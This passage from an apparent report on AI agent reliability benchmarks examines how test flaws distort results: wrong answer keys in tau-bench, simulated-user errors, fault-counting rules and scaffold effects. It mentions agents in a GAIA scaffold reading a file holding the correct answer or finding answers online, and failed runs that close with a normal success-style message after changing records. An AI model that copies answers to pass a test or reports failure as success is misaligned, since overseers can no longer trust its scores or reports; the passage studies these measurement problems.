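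Failed runs may also look successful. An analysis of 79,853 failed runs on the business tasks found that in 67% of them, the agent changed some records, the last tool response showed no error, and the run ended with a normal closing message. A company that watched only for crashes and error messages would have missed these failures.

### Measurement faults that imitate unreliability

Some apparent unreliability comes from flaws in the test. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, some answer keys contained wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous or asked for flights on dates that had already passed.

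When Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out, accuracy rose in every case and calibration improved, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. The likely reason is that a wrong answer key makes even a perfect agent fail every time, which counts as perfect consistency, so removing such tasks can lower the average. If all 24 tasks had been impossible, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on both accuracy and pass^8. An agent may interpret an ambiguous task correctly in some runs and not in others, so removing ambiguous tasks should raise consistency. Removing both kinds together can therefore leave consistency roughly unchanged.

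Simulated users also cause failures. The developers of the business tasks had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated user's replies for invented or contradictory facts. The models flagged 6.3%, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags. The sample of 1,000 conversations per agent contained about 53 flagged replies for GPT-5.4 and 9 for Claude Opus 5. If half of the flags were correct and each real error ruined a different run, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on about 58% of tasks at the user error rate seen with GPT-5.4, and on 91% at the rate seen with Opus 5. These are worst cases, and an agent's confusing questions may provoke some of the errors. Even so, the simulated user could account for part of the gap between the two models.

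The developers of the business tasks also count interface errors and other system faults as failures, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues retry when they occur. If a fault struck one run in 200, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 90% of the business tasks, but its score on the desktop tasks wouldn't change. The first rule pushes the business study towards its main finding of a large reliability gap, and the second pushes the desktop study towards its main finding of near-complete repeatability.

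A flawed test can also make agents look more reliable than they are. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA scaffold, they found that agents could read a file containing the correct answer and could look up answers on copies of the benchmark online. An agent that copies the answer will succeed every time. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task with an Excel file, so their failures looked perfectly consistent. They corrected these faults for the final version of their paper.

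The old formula for outcome consistency, which they also corrected, gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in three. The new formula gives the first agent 0.36 and the second 0.04. The main conclusion still held after both corrections.

The Princeton study used a single scaffold for each benchmark, which could distort the trend because a scaffold may suit some models better than others. In the desktop study, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 61.8% when the researchers called it directly and 75.6% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. At medium effort, it scored higher when called directly (75.6%) than in Codex (67.6%). These are single runs of 50 tasks, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the comparison shows the risk of judging a model from one scaffold.

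The other feature is the temperature of 0, which reasoning models don't allow, so they ran at their default settings. Reasoning models are more common among the newer releases. If a temperature of 0 makes a model more repeatable, the older models had an advantage and the study understates the improvement over time. The SWE-bench Verified results described earlier suggest that this bias is small.
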